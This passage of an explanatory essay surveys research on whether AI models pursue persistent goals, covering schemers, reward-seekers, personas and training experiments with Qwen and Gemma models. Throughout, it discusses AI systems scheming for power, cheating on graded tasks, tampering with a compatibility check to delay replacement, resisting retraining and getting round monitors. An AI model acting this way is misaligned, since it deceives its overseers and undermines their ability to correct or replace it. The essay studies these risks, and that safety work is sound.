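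Carlsmith's wider report on scheming makes the generalisation assumption, which is that models "will generalize off distribution in competent ways predicted by the goals" we attribute to them. Carlsmith adopts it to ask which goals training would produce in such models, but does not claim that real models will be like this. Carlsmith considers confusion about goal-directedness one of the most likely ways that thinking about AI alignment as a whole has gone wrong. When a model earns high reward, we should ask both which goal it has and whether attributing any goal to it would predict its behaviour in new situations.

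If the coding agent is cleanly goal-directed, we can predict its behaviour fairly confidently once we know its goal. An agent whose goal is to write as much working code as it can will want to delay its replacement, unless the risk is too great, while one whose goal is for the company to have working code should welcome a newer model that is better at the job. Both goals would have led to the same behaviour in training. Even if the agent is perfectly competent, whether it resists replacement depends on whether its goal includes writing the code itself.

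A messy agent is harder to predict, because it may be able to plan only for the kinds of problem it learned on. It might organise a complicated software upgrade well but never use that skill to plan its own future. But messiness does not guarantee safety, since people are messy and some of them seek power.

Carlsmith has some intuition that schemers need cleaner goal-directedness than most other types of model. A schemer behaves well because it calculates that this will lead to power, and it must be able to stop when its opportunity comes, so its good behaviour cannot consist entirely of fixed habits. Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. AlphaStar adapts to its opponents flexibly enough that we can say it tries to win, but it would need to be much more goal-directed to play well only as a step towards power after training.

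If a model's values and abilities are not fully separate, a schemer might also do its job worse. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for work on a factory farm. Bob is an animal rights advocate who wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work and does not care about animals. Bob would probably do the job worse, however hard he tried, because horror and pity would distract him. If the same is true of AIs, training could favour a model that likes its tasks over one that performs them with an ulterior motive. But spies can work well for governments they despise, so this is not a safe general rule.

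### The dispute over goal realism

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object more fundamentally to the idea of a goal slot. In 2024, they criticised the argument that training will probably produce schemers because so many different long-term goals would lead to scheming. They compared it to an argument about a network trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, so vastly more of the functions that fit the examples get most other sums wrong than get them right. If we only counted functions, we would expect the network to fail on new sums, but in practice networks do learn to add.

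Belrose and Pope prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that a model learns many responses to particular contexts and we summarise them by ascribing a goal to it. The alternative is *goal realism*, the view that a goal is a real thing inside the model that causes its behaviour. If goal realism were true, counting could make more sense for goals than for functions. Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce a separate part that holds a goal, because networks trained as a whole generally perform better than networks assembled from separate modules.

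Even if a system does have an explicit internal objective, the system as a whole may not pursue it. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes plans for an operation, another network estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They think that, with enough plans to choose from, the planner would find ones that exploit flaws in the estimates, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate, rather than blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. Such a planner would be useless, but it wouldn't be scheming to prevent lawsuits.

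Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do sometimes explain behaviour. Someone buys a flight to New York because they want to go there and know the flight will take them. If a model reasons about its goals as well as a strategic person does, calling it goal-directed is more than a convenient summary of its behaviour.

Carlsmith also defended a modest role for counting. If a city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we only know that a resident ate out on Saturday, we should think it fairly likely that they ate Chinese food. If we then learned that they prefer golf to the city's many cinemas, we would still know little about their taste in food. Similarly, to be confident that training will not produce schemers, we would need evidence about schemers in particular, not just evidence that networks can learn to add.

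A goal reductionist would predict the coding agent's behaviour from what it did in similar situations. If it often edited tests without permission in training, it may do the same to the compatibility check. But this requires knowing which training situations the model will treat as similar, and Belrose and Pope leave open which patterns of behaviour will prevail in unfamiliar situations. They say training only has to produce systems that behave well in the scenarios those systems are likely to encounter. Commenters objected that training can only do this for scenarios like the ones it included. One cited the very low birth rates in South Korea and China as a sign that human behaviour can depart from what evolution selected for.

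One can reject goal realism without rejecting the generalisation assumption, because the assumption is only about how a model behaves. Belrose and Pope did not mean to deny that goals will describe some AIs well.

### Planning that depends on context

A model might plan very well without having a goal that it pursues in every context. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a 2024 dialogue between the AI safety researchers Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott, MacDermott distinguishes two kinds of consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses actions for their results. One kind works towards the same goal in every context, while the other has goals that depend on the context. Both can be highly capable, but MacDermott considers the kind with a fixed goal much more obviously dangerous.

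For example, an AI that carries out a six-month machine learning project has to set objectives, test ideas and revise its plans. It may also know how to hack into a server and use its GPUs, the chips that run most AI experiments. But it might never consider doing so when it plans, because it has only learned to plan with the resources that people give it. MacDermott adds that a system could be more consequentialist in some activities than in others. It might choose chess moves by looking ahead, but repeat jokes it has heard without considering their effect.

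Gillen doubts that an AI capable of original research would stay within such limits. Researchers constantly notice that they lack something, work out how to get it, and use it in further planning. An AI that had practised this in thousands of contexts would probably do the same when it lacked GPUs. Gillen claims that any genuinely novel six-month project has more than ten parts that are less like the training data than a plan to get GPUs is.

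MacDermott had no refutation but wasn't persuaded. A system might become more capable by getting better at using and combining habits it already has, without acquiring a more general way of planning. Settling the question would require a way to measure how different two tasks are for a trained model, and they had to rely on intuition instead. Gillen also thinks that goals that depend on context are unstable under reflection.

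If the coding agent is a context-dependent planner, it will work hard to fix the bug and will probably not think about its replacement. The prediction is less clear if Friday's handover would interrupt the repair. On MacDermott's view, the agent might hurry, or leave notes for the newer model, if it had learned to handle other deadlines that way. On Gillen's view, it would be more likely to realise that it could gain time by making the check fail. Even then, it would have a reason to delay the handover only until it had finished the repair.

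An experiment at Anthropic provides an example of motives that depend on context. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) reports that Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The resulting model often cheated on graded tasks. In other settings it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the internet. But the researchers could get it to do these things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. A coding agent like this might leave the compatibility check alone in ordinary work but tamper with it if it thought it was being graded on keeping its job.

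### The persona selection model

Much of the text that a language model first learns to predict is by or about people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that predicting such text teaches the model to simulate the characters in it, including their beliefs and aims. They call these characters *personas*. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character that users talk to. We should therefore predict what an AI assistant will do in a new situation by asking what a character with the Assistant's traits would do there.

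This theory can explain why narrow training sometimes has broad effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Someone who secretly puts security holes in code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so this training makes the Assistant more like a malicious character. The broad change did not occur when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, since writing it on request doesn't suggest malice.

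*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds evidence from inside the models. It examines persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. The vectors form early in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers can still use them to strengthen or weaken the same traits after all later training.

A coding agent with the persona of a conscientious engineer would probably leave the check alone and might mention its conflict of interest, while one with the persona of a resentful employee might sabotage the check. The agent also knows that it is an AI, and its training data includes stories in which AIs turn against people. Marks and colleagues note that few fictional characters are comfortable being turned off or modified, so they favour adding stories about AIs that are.

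A good character might also resist replacement for good reasons. Marks and colleagues predict that because Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, it will also prefer that nobody retrain it to answer them. By the same reasoning, a conscientious engineer might delay a newer model that it believed to be dangerous. Our confidence in any of these predictions depends on how well we know the character and whether the character determines everything the model does.

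Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the underlying network has aims of its own. On one view, it has none and is like an operating system that runs the Assistant. On the opposite view, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could stop doing so in an extreme enough situation. One possibility in between is that training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas to keep users engaged, even if no persona has that aim.

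One of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect what the model writes when the Assistant isn't speaking. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a simple probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In many variants of the experiment, the version without later training typically gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability. This is evidence against treating the trained network as only a predictor of text, though it doesn't show that the network has alien goals.

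*Story Imprinting* (2026) supports the theory but also complicates it. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of these, a helpful character begins to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. In other experiments, models more often picked up habits from characters who resembled the Assistant, such as helpful and polite ones. This fits the idea that a model represents the Assistant much as it represents other characters.

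But some of the habits were arbitrary, such as talking about bees when someone says not to do something. We could not have predicted these from the Assistant's general character, because they don't belong to any familiar type of person. A coding agent might likewise behave like a conscientious engineer for months and then sabotage the compatibility check because a colleague was rude to it.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* expresses confidence that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confidence that they explain all of that behavior or will keep explaining as much of it. Longer and more intensive training after the text-prediction stage might make models less like characters. Marks and colleagues did not notice this in 2025, although developers substantially increased such training that year.

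### How the types compare

These types can overlap. For example, a persona might scheme, and a schemer might be messy. For each type, the table describes what we should expect if that type fits the model well as a whole.

| Type | Does its goal persist? | Is it competent off-distribution? | Does instrumental convergence apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Probably, but what it counts as reward after training is unclear | Yes | Weakly if episodes are short, more strongly if they are long or it can seize control of its reward |
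| Influence-seeker | Probably | Yes | Yes, though staying deployed is already close to its final goal |
| Schemer | Usually, but its goal may vary with context | Yes, because scheming requires it | Yes, strongly |
| Kludge | It has no single goal | Probably not when success requires an unprecedented strategy | Usually not, unless one of its motives favours power |
| Cleanly goal-directed agent | Yes | Yes, within the limits of its abilities | Yes, if power would serve its particular goal |
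| Messily goal-directed agent | Partly | Unevenly | To some extent, as with people |
| Context-dependent planner | Only within a context | Yes within familiar kinds of task, disputed beyond them | Within a task, disputed beyond it |
| Persona | As long as the model keeps simulating the same character | As far as the underlying model's abilities allow | Depends on the character |

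## Arguments that more capable models will fit the assumption

Someone who thinks current models are bundles of habits, or characters with limited aims, may still expect more capable models to be different. If difficult tasks require pursuing outcomes consistently, developers who train for capability will end up with the kind of AI that Omohundro and Bostrom described. Shah's 2023 review contains several of the arguments for this.

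### The preference and planning assumptions

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that two well-known stories of how AI might take over depend on the same two assumptions. One story is about a schemer, and the other is about an AI that maximises its reward.

The *preference assumption* is that training will by default produce models whose preferences about outcomes are context-independent and beyond-episode. A preference is *context-independent* if it stays much the same from one episode to the next, so that a model that values diamonds while writing code also values them while giving medical advice. It is *beyond-episode* if it concerns what happens after the current episode ends. The *planning assumption* is that the model will plan to achieve exactly the outcomes its preferences rank highly, meaning that it will represent an outcome internally and choose actions mainly because they are likely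 to bring it about. The essay calls the combination of these assumptions *Consequentialist Planning*.

This claim is stronger than the generalisation assumption. A model could competently pursue its attributed goal in every new situation even if that goal were only to finish whatever its user asked for. Instrumental convergence would apply to such a model, but only as far as power helped with the task.

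The essay draws much the same distinction as MacDermott between planners with one fixed goal and planners whose goals depend on the context. Gillen and Barnett argue that powerful models will approximately optimise for outcomes. The essay replies that a model may pursue some outcome in every episode without pursuing the same one in all of them. Evidence that models plan well and get around obstacles does not show that they pursue the same outcome across episodes, as the takeover stories assume.

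### Hard tasks and coherent planning

One argument is that an AI able to design and build machines out of individual molecules must be choosing its actions coherently for their results. On this view, we cannot tell which goal it will have, but we can predict that it will seek resources and manipulate or remove people in its way. In a stronger version, a few simple patterns, such as getting things that let you do more later, produce most powerful thinking, and they are so useful that it would be very hard to produce a powerful AI without them. Shah did not have high confidence in either version.

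*Two Tales of AI Takeover* tries to reconstruct the reasoning from remarks by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. If a model reliably gives helpful answers, something must select those answers over others, so the model applies some criterion in every context. To do useful work, it must also take account of what will happen after the episode. A system that applies a criterion consistently will behave roughly as if it had a utility function.

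The essay accepts much of this but denies that it leads to a fixed goal. The criterion might be to do what the user asks, within certain standards of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In one episode, a user wants to be on time for a meeting next Thursday, so the model sets reminders. In another, it investigates a scientific question. The model applies the same criterion both times. Being on time on Thursday is an outcome beyond the episode, but each goal comes from the prompt and disappears with it. We could write down a utility function that fits all this behaviour, as we can for any policy, but that wouldn't mean the model works by maximising it.

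This reply weakens the case for a persistent goal more than the case for competence. If a user asks an AI to keep a company profitable for ten years, the prompt itself supplies a goal that money and continued operation would help achieve. Shah discussed a similar contrast between an AI that designs a more efficient fusion reactor and one that runs the fusion company. The first would work within a fixed budget, as a human engineer would, without trying to raise more money, while the second's job would include getting more resources. Gillen and Barnett suggest that training on ambitious tasks may leave a model with ambitious motives of its own, though they accept that there is initially little reason to expect completely stable goals.

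### General-purpose search

A *general-purpose search* is a procedure that takes any goal and looks for a plan to achieve it. One such procedure can replace many specialised ones, so training may well produce one. If a model works this way, the usual argument for instrumental convergence applies, because a search through enough plans will find some that involve gaining power. Shah thought future systems might plausibly be built this way, but saw this as only one of many possible designs.

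Even if he was too cautious, a search procedure that works for any goal does not determine which goal a model pursues. Satellite navigation, for example, can find a route to any address, but the driver chooses the destination. General-purpose search is therefore a good reason to expect step 4 of the argument from training to power-seeking, which concerns competence, but it does not establish step 3, that the goal persists.

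A defender can answer that temporary goals tend to become permanent, because a model has an instrumental reason to keep whatever goal it has. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* replies, much as Gallow and Thorstad do about power, that this reason need not be decisive given everything else the model values. Suppose a model is arranging a financial trade only because it values helping its user. Making itself want that trade forever would do nothing to help the user.

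Some recent observations suggest that a model's planning can be general while its goals remain local. Astral Codex Ten describes a theory by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable for everyday work. Users have often reported that these models cheat on benchmarks, but Nostalgebraist has seen only irritating habits, such as overconfidence and clickbait phrasing, rather than elaborate deception or hacking. The theory is that two kinds of misbehaviour generalise differently. Reflexes need no reasoning and carry over from training to ordinary use, so a model may keep writing clickbait after a user has objected a hundred times. Goal-seeking behaviour takes many steps and depends on what they will achieve, so a model that hacks a website to pass a benchmark has no reason to hack when it would not help.

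This fits the experiment by Qi and colleagues, whose model cheated mostly when it expected a grade. But John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, offered another explanation, as Astral Codex Ten understands it. Training uses automated graders, which a model can hack, and looser grading schemes, where it can only flatter or game the grader. Models may correctly treat human users as more like the looser schemes. If so, a model that hacks a benchmark and flatters a user may be pursuing the same goal with the method that suits each case. Its good behaviour in ordinary use would then be poor evidence that it pursues the goal only in training.

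### Selection for high scores

Flawed scoring selects against models that want what their developers intended, so strong enough selection should favour models that care directly about their score. Shah would be fairly confident in this argument if training worked as well as possible. But the first superhuman systems will fall far short of the best possible score, so models that think in some other way might also reach superhuman performance.

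Evidence of score-seeking has strengthened since Shah wrote. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, argues that current training methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He says that penalising cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly.

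This still leaves open what such a model would want in situations where it receives no reward. In training, reward determines how strongly the algorithm adjusts the model. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* points out that this concept has no clear meaning outside training. A model that took over the world for the sake of reward would have to extend the concept to something that exists after deployment, such as a number stored in a particular data centre, and care about that. Training doesn't require this, because a model that cared only about reward on the current episode would score just as well.

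The essay describes an alternative, the "narrow sycophant", which pursues reward when it is available and otherwise falls back on the kinds of behaviour that used to earn it. Similarly, people who lose their religious faith do not usually devote themselves to doing what God would have wanted if God existed. The discussion under *Physics of RL* raises another possibility, that a reward-seeker asks what a good grader would reward if there were one, and behaves perfectly well. These are predictions about how a concept extends to new cases, and we cannot tell from high scores in training which is right.

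### Varied training

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij of Apollo Research and colleagues published a mathematical framework that predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An *environment* here is a kind of task together with the way training scores it.

The underlying process is selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses it with the Price equation, which George Price introduced to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. Leaving out a term for changes that occur during transmission, the equation is

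change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z measures how much an attempt at a task shows some trait, w is how strongly selection favours that attempt, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if selection tends to favour attempts that show more of the trait.

Suppose a model reasons about how someone will grade it in 10% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 80% of the time and the others 40%, and each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their success. The average success rate is 44%, and the covariance between success and reasoning about grading is 0.08 − 0.44 × 0.1 = 0.036. The share of attempts with such reasoning therefore rises by 0.036/0.44, or about 8 percentage points, in the first round. It reaches 64% after four rounds.

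Reasoning about grading became more common because it was correlated with success, and the reward function did not have to include a term for it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* calls such traits hitchhikers. If the model had never reasoned about grading, the covariance between that reasoning and success would have been zero, and selection could not have made the reasoning more common.

The example also holds both success rates fixed, whereas a real model would get better at the task itself. If the other attempts also reached an 80% success rate after two rounds, the covariance would be zero from then on, and the share of attempts that reason about the grader would stop growing at about 31%. For such reasoning to become common, it has to spread before more direct methods catch up.

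Training on many kinds of task can slow a model's learning of the direct methods. If developers can run 10,000 attempts and divide them equally among 100 kinds of task, the model gets only 100 attempts at each, so skills that work for just one kind will improve more slowly than if every attempt were at that kind. But skill at working out what a grader wants may be useful for all 100, so practice on any of them could help with the rest.

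*Physics of RL* gives explicit conditions for this in a toy model. The model divides attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward (reward-seeking) and those that do not (the direct approach). Each approach has an initial skill level, a rate of improvement with practice, and a degree of transfer between environments, and both can eventually reach a perfect score. With one environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts out more successful and the direct approach does not improve too fast, or if it improves fast enough to overtake the direct approach. In simulations with many different environments, reward-seeking became more common as the number of environments increased, provided that it gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than direct skills. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to become dominant, and this relation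 was nearly linear on a log-log plot.

These conditions may not hold in real training. In the toy model, getting better at a task directly does not help an attempt that also involves reasoning about reward, which *Physics of RL* describes as probably unrealistic. If direct skill did help, reward-seeking would spread more easily. But one commenter argued that if reward-seeking mostly relies on direct skill, a model may do better to improve that skill than to spend effort on another. A second commenter thought that motives specific to a context might make the best strategies there easier to notice and learn. The first commenter also pointed out that arithmetic, too, generalises widely without being a form of reward-seeking.

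*Two Tales of AI Takeover* cites an argument that more varied training makes fixed preferences less likely. If a model starts to want diamonds in every context, each additional kind of task is another chance for this desire to lower its score. This is compatible with van der Weij and colleagues' prediction, because a reward-seeker adapts its behavior to each task's scoring and so avoids the penalty. More varied training could therefore produce fitness-seekers in place of kludges while making an unconditional desire for diamonds less likely. A schemer would be an exception, since it would hide its desire for diamonds whenever acting on it would reduce its reward.

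### Simple goals and limited goals

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that cover many examples. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has argued that for a sufficiently capable model, turning its early rules of thumb into a long-term goal would be a simple change. Limits also seem to make a goal more complicated. For example, "get diamonds" is shorter than "get diamonds in these situations but not those, and stop on Friday". The tendency to learn simple patterns might therefore favour goals that apply everywhere and never expire.

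According to *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, this only seems right if we already picture the model as having a broad goal that training must restrict. Many ordinary goals have limits built in. Someone who sets out to bake bread, win a chess match or arrange appointments without clashes knows when they have finished. People usually want these things for the sake of something else, but according to the essay, there is no reason why a model would have to.

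It also compares a schemer with a model that follows instructions. Both must work out what each task requires and how a well-behaved assistant would act. The schemer must also have a long-term goal, derive its present behaviour from that goal, and watch for an opportunity to take over, so any claim that the schemer is simpler overall needs an explanation. Shah objects that simplicity rules out only fairly extreme behaviour. We can predict that an advanced AI won't set money on fire or believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but several simple algorithms may fit the same training, as they did in the mazes.

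Shah also rejects the opposite, more reassuring argument that models may care only about finishing short tasks because developers mostly train them on such tasks. A chief executive's daily work matters because of its effect on the company over many years, and a model that learned to do such work might come to care directly about the company's long-term success.

Limited goals may not make an AI safe. A commenter on *Two Tales of AI Takeover* imagined an AI that cares only about its current episode but can make that episode as long as it likes by hacking. In the commenter's other scenario, the AI spends the first half of the episode building a second AI, which takes over the universe and then spends a trillion years working out the best way for the first AI's episode to end. Neither scenario requires the AI to have preferences about what happens beyond its episode, but both still require the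 planning assumption, because an AI that thought about its episode only in familiar ways would never come up with such plans.

### Reflection

A model's goals might also change after training because it thinks about them. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* describes "SuperClaude", a hypothetical future assistant that handles long tasks, remembers some of its conclusions, and starts out helpful, harmless and honest. To keep a long project on track, it needs to ask why it is doing each part. For example, it sorts product reviews to evaluate a product, and it evaluates the product because a user asked. Usually it will then hand over its results, but the same reasoning could lead it to ask why it does what users ask, a question its training has not clearly answered.

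Such reasoning can take a model off-distribution while its surroundings stay the same. A person deciding whether to give a stranger five dollars may wonder what they would do the next hundred times somebody asked. SuperClaude might reason about how its values would apply if it ran the world, a situation very unlike those in its training. It could conclude that its goal is just to follow instructions, or to be helpful and harmless in the way its developers intended. But it could also conclude that preventing harm means forcing people to be safe, or that its habits imply different goals that it should combine into one.

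The essay also gives a reason why reflection might make an agent's goals more unified. An agent that wants both to make paperclips and to collect stamps cannot put maximum effort into both. Once it realises this, it has a reason to decide which goal matters more and to make sure its future self sticks to the decision. A model that used to adopt whatever goal a user gave it might then hold firm beliefs about its own priorities. Ngo describes a related process in which an agent gives up some of its existing values for simpler ones, with utilitarianism as the clearest example. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* replies that a model could organise its values around something other than an outcome. For example, a model that had learned to accept correction from people might make accepting correction its basic value.

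Mallen, whose own theory explains AI motives mainly by selection in training, concedes that reflection may turn out to be their main cause. If so, a model that had settled its priorities might pursue them more consistently in new situations, which would support the generalisation assumption. But reflection could also weaken the assumption, because the model might settle on a different goal from the one observers had attributed to it using evidence from before it reflected.

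Direct evidence is scarce. As of September 2025, the essay had found no experiment on how a model's reasoning about its goals affects those goals. The closest was a 2024 study by Lucassen and colleagues, which tested whether language models of the GPT-4 generation could sensibly move from a subgoal to the goal behind it. In anecdotes about long conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4o also fairly often claimed to be conscious and to have the goal of survival. A user took part in each conversation, so the anecdotes do not show what the model would have concluded by itself.

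### Several motives, and motives that are not about outcomes

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes the picture of AI behind many of these arguments, saying that models in practice are not focused on one coherent goal. This is evidence against treating current models like Omohundro's chess-playing robot, but weaker evidence about whether more varied training or reflection will unify the goals of later models. Having many motives also doesn't guarantee safety, because several of them may favour the same action. For example, a model that wants to finish its work, protect its user and satisfy its curiosity has three reasons to avoid being switched off.

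Carlsmith points to motives that concern actions themselves rather than their results. An AI with such motives might refuse to lie or disable a monitor, even if it expected to prefer the outcome of doing so. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives the example of a sprinter who badly wants a gold medal but wouldn't poison the other runners, even if she could get away with it. She may still plan her training and her race very well. A model like her would violate the planning assumption, because it would pass up some actions that best served its preferences about outcomes.

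The objection is that a capable planner may find a way round such motives. An AI that refuses to lie could mislead people with carefully chosen true statements, and one that refuses to disable a monitor could write another program that disables it. The more plans the AI can consider, the more likely it is to find one that its scruples do not cover. The sprinter would presumably also refuse to pay someone else to poison her rivals, because she objects to winning that way. An AI's scruples would have to generalise like hers, and at least as far as its planning does. If nearly all its training tasks reward good planning, and only a few involve turning down a forbidden shortcut, the planning may well generalise further.

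## Experiments in which training leaves the new behaviour open

A model's ability to plan might generalise to more situations than its scruples do, and we cannot tell from a record of its training whether it will. Researchers can test smaller versions of this question. They choose two behaviours that call for the same actions on every training prompt but different actions on a separate set of test prompts, then train a model and test it. In CoinRun, for example, the two behaviours were getting the coin and going right, and researchers moved the coin to separate them. Training favours neither behaviour, so the test shows which one the model carried over.

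These experiments also allow a fair test of goal attribution. We can nearly always find a goal that fits a result we already know, so the test is whether someone who attributed a goal to the model beforehand would have predicted the result.

### Behaviour-compatible training

Dylan Xu, Alek Westover, Vivek Hebbar and colleagues ran many experiments of this kind, mostly on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B-A22B. They wanted to know when a schemer could keep its goal through training by behaving as its developers want. They tested whether a model that behaves well on the prompts developers can train on, but badly on some others, keeps the bad behaviour after further training on the good behaviour. The researchers call such training *behaviour-compatible training*, because it reinforces only what the model already does on the training prompts.

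One of their experiments uses a language tag:

1. Each training prompt tells the model to respond according to the metadata, includes a tag that sets the language to English, and asks an ordinary question, such as how to make a cake.
2. Before the experiment, the model already answers more than 95% of these prompts in English. If the tag says Spanish, it answers in Spanish.
3. The researchers train the model to imitate English answers to the training prompts, written by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.
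4. They then test it on prompts in which the tag says Spanish.

The trained model answered in English whatever the tag said. Its teacher, GPT-4o mini, did follow Spanish tags, so the model had not copied this behaviour from it.

The rules "follow the tag" and "always answer in English" fit the training prompts equally well, but an observer had good reason to prefer the first. Developers put great effort into training models to follow instructions, and this model had obeyed Spanish tags before this training. Anyone who attributed to it the goal of following instructions would have predicted an answer in Spanish. The researchers were somewhat surprised that such training could affect instruction-following at all.

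The same thing happened in other settings. In one, the training prompts asked for correct answers to maths problems, and the test prompts asked the model to play a careless student and make at least one arithmetic mistake. After training, the model still answered the test problems correctly. In another, the training prompts included a reminder to use normal capitalisation, and the model kept using normal capitalisation when a test prompt asked for all capitals.

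A badly damaged model might also answer in English because it could no longer read the tag or write Spanish. The researchers therefore counted a result as a *transfer* only if the model kept most of its abilities. At first they required it to keep more than 90% of its original score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Nostalgebraist objected that training a model on text it would not have written often makes it worse at following instructions in general, so a transfer might be just one effect of that decline. MMLU would hardly reveal this, since each question asks for one short answer. The researchers then also required more than 90% of the original performance on a set of olympiad problems and on FollowBench, a test of instruction-following. Their main conclusions stayed the same.

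So the models often stopped following instructions in the one respect the experiment tested but remained competent in others. In the argument from training to power-seeking, step 3 failed and step 4 was not relevant, because the model still answered questions well but no longer did what its attributed goal required. Where training had lowered a model's scores, as few as ten examples from the relevant benchmark often restored them without bringing back the old response to the test prompts. The researchers infer that their more aggressive training had suppressed these abilities without removing them.

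The researchers compared four training methods. In *off-policy supervised fine-tuning*, the model imitates another model's answers, as in the language-tag experiment. In *self-distillation*, it imitates its own. The other two were reinforcement learning with different reward functions. All four could cause transfer, but imitating another model did so most often. Self-distillation damaged abilities less, so it compared better once they adopted the stricter conditions. It is also the most puzzling case, because the model was learning to give answers it already gave.

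### Flags and varied training

Transfer was especially common in what the researchers call *flag settings*, where the prompt contains a rule with two branches and a flag that determines which one applies. For example, the rule might be to mention elephants if the flag is 0 and cats otherwise. If the flag was always 0 in training, the trained model usually mentioned elephants even when the flag was 1. This happened in almost all flag settings, including when the researchers mixed in ordinary examples of instruction-following.

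Transfer was much rarer when the training prompt contained only the instruction that applied than when it contained the whole rule. The researchers found this by comparing some rules from an earlier project with a plain version of each. For example, one rule told the model to refuse to write a haiku if a number x was less than 0.9 and to write it otherwise. In the plain version, the training prompts just asked it to refuse and the test prompts just asked it to write.

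The researchers suggest an explanation based on linear regression. Suppose that a model predicts a quantity y from an ordinary input x and a flag f:

predicted y = a·x + b·f.

If f is 0 throughout training, b has no effect on the predictions, so fitting the data does not hold b at any particular value. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, such as λ(a² + b²). With a step size of η, this penalty multiplies b by 1 − 2ηλ at each training step. If 2ηλ is 0.01, b shrinks by 1% per step and halves about every 69 steps, until setting f to 1 would barely change the predictions. If f were sometimes 1 during training, a shrinking b would cause errors, and correcting them would keep b from shrinking to zero.

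This also suggests why more varied training preserved instruction-following. When the language tag in training was English, French or German at random, the model had to use the tag to determine which language to answer in, and it later answered in Spanish when given a Spanish tag. Varying the tag only among English, British English and Scottish English was not enough, and the model answered a Spanish tag in some form of English.

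The researchers describe the pattern loosely as "saving work". A model can save work by ignoring a tag that never changes, but not one it must read anyway. They do not find this theory satisfactory. It does not explain why the ability to read the tag should decay before all the other abilities that the training prompts leave unused, and it is often unclear in advance what would save a model work.

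The results also depended on details that no obvious theory would pick out:

| Instruction in training | Instruction in the test | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| Tag says English | Tag says Spanish | Answered in English |
| Tag says Spanish | Tag says English | Followed the tag |
| Mention elephants | Mention cats | Followed the instruction |
| Mention plants | Mention animals | Mentioned plants |

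The first two rows differ only in which language came first. "Follow the tag" correctly predicts only the second result, and "keep using the language from training" only the first. Qwen had learned from much more English text than Spanish, which could explain the results after the fact, but the researchers find this explanation unsatisfying. The model also did not always favour English. In an earlier set of experiments, they wrote a flag rule in Spanish and trained the model on Spanish answers. With a high *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step adjusts the model, it became much more likely to use Spanish even when the flag called for English.

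The learning rate mattered more than one might expect. If 100 steps at a high rate were enough to cause transfer, in some settings 6,000 steps or more at a tenth of that rate would not have been, even though 1,000 would be the proportional equivalent. Someone who tested only the lower rate could conclude that the model's behaviour was robust when a higher rate would have changed it. Transfer was also less common in smaller Qwen models, although the researchers had expected larger models to keep their original behaviour better.

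Wording can matter for safety measures too. In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell a model to exploit flawed tests during training, hoping that it won't do so later when told not to. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters this way on 1,073 examples of reward hacking, and the method substantially reduced hacking in the test. When they expressed the same instruction as a flag, with 0 for hacking and 1 for doing what the user intended, it worked no better than no inoculation. Rewording the test prompt restored the effect.

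The researchers' best guess is that no short theory will explain which settings transfer. If they are right, it will be hard to predict a model's behaviour from its goal alone, since a goal of following instructions should not depend on whether an instruction mentions cats or animals. The implications for schemers are less clear. Qwen had no reason to protect its response to Spanish tags, whereas a schemer might notice that training was changing it and try to prevent this. Experiments in which a single flag separates training from deployment may also make hidden behaviour look easier to remove than it would be if the two situations differed in many ways.

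### Training that selects between policies

Training a model on one kind of prompt can also make its behaviour on another kind less similar to the trained behaviour. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models that do this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They started with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and a set of multiple-choice questions, each labelled as coming from distribution A or distribution B. The labels were unrelated to the questions, which were identical in both distributions.

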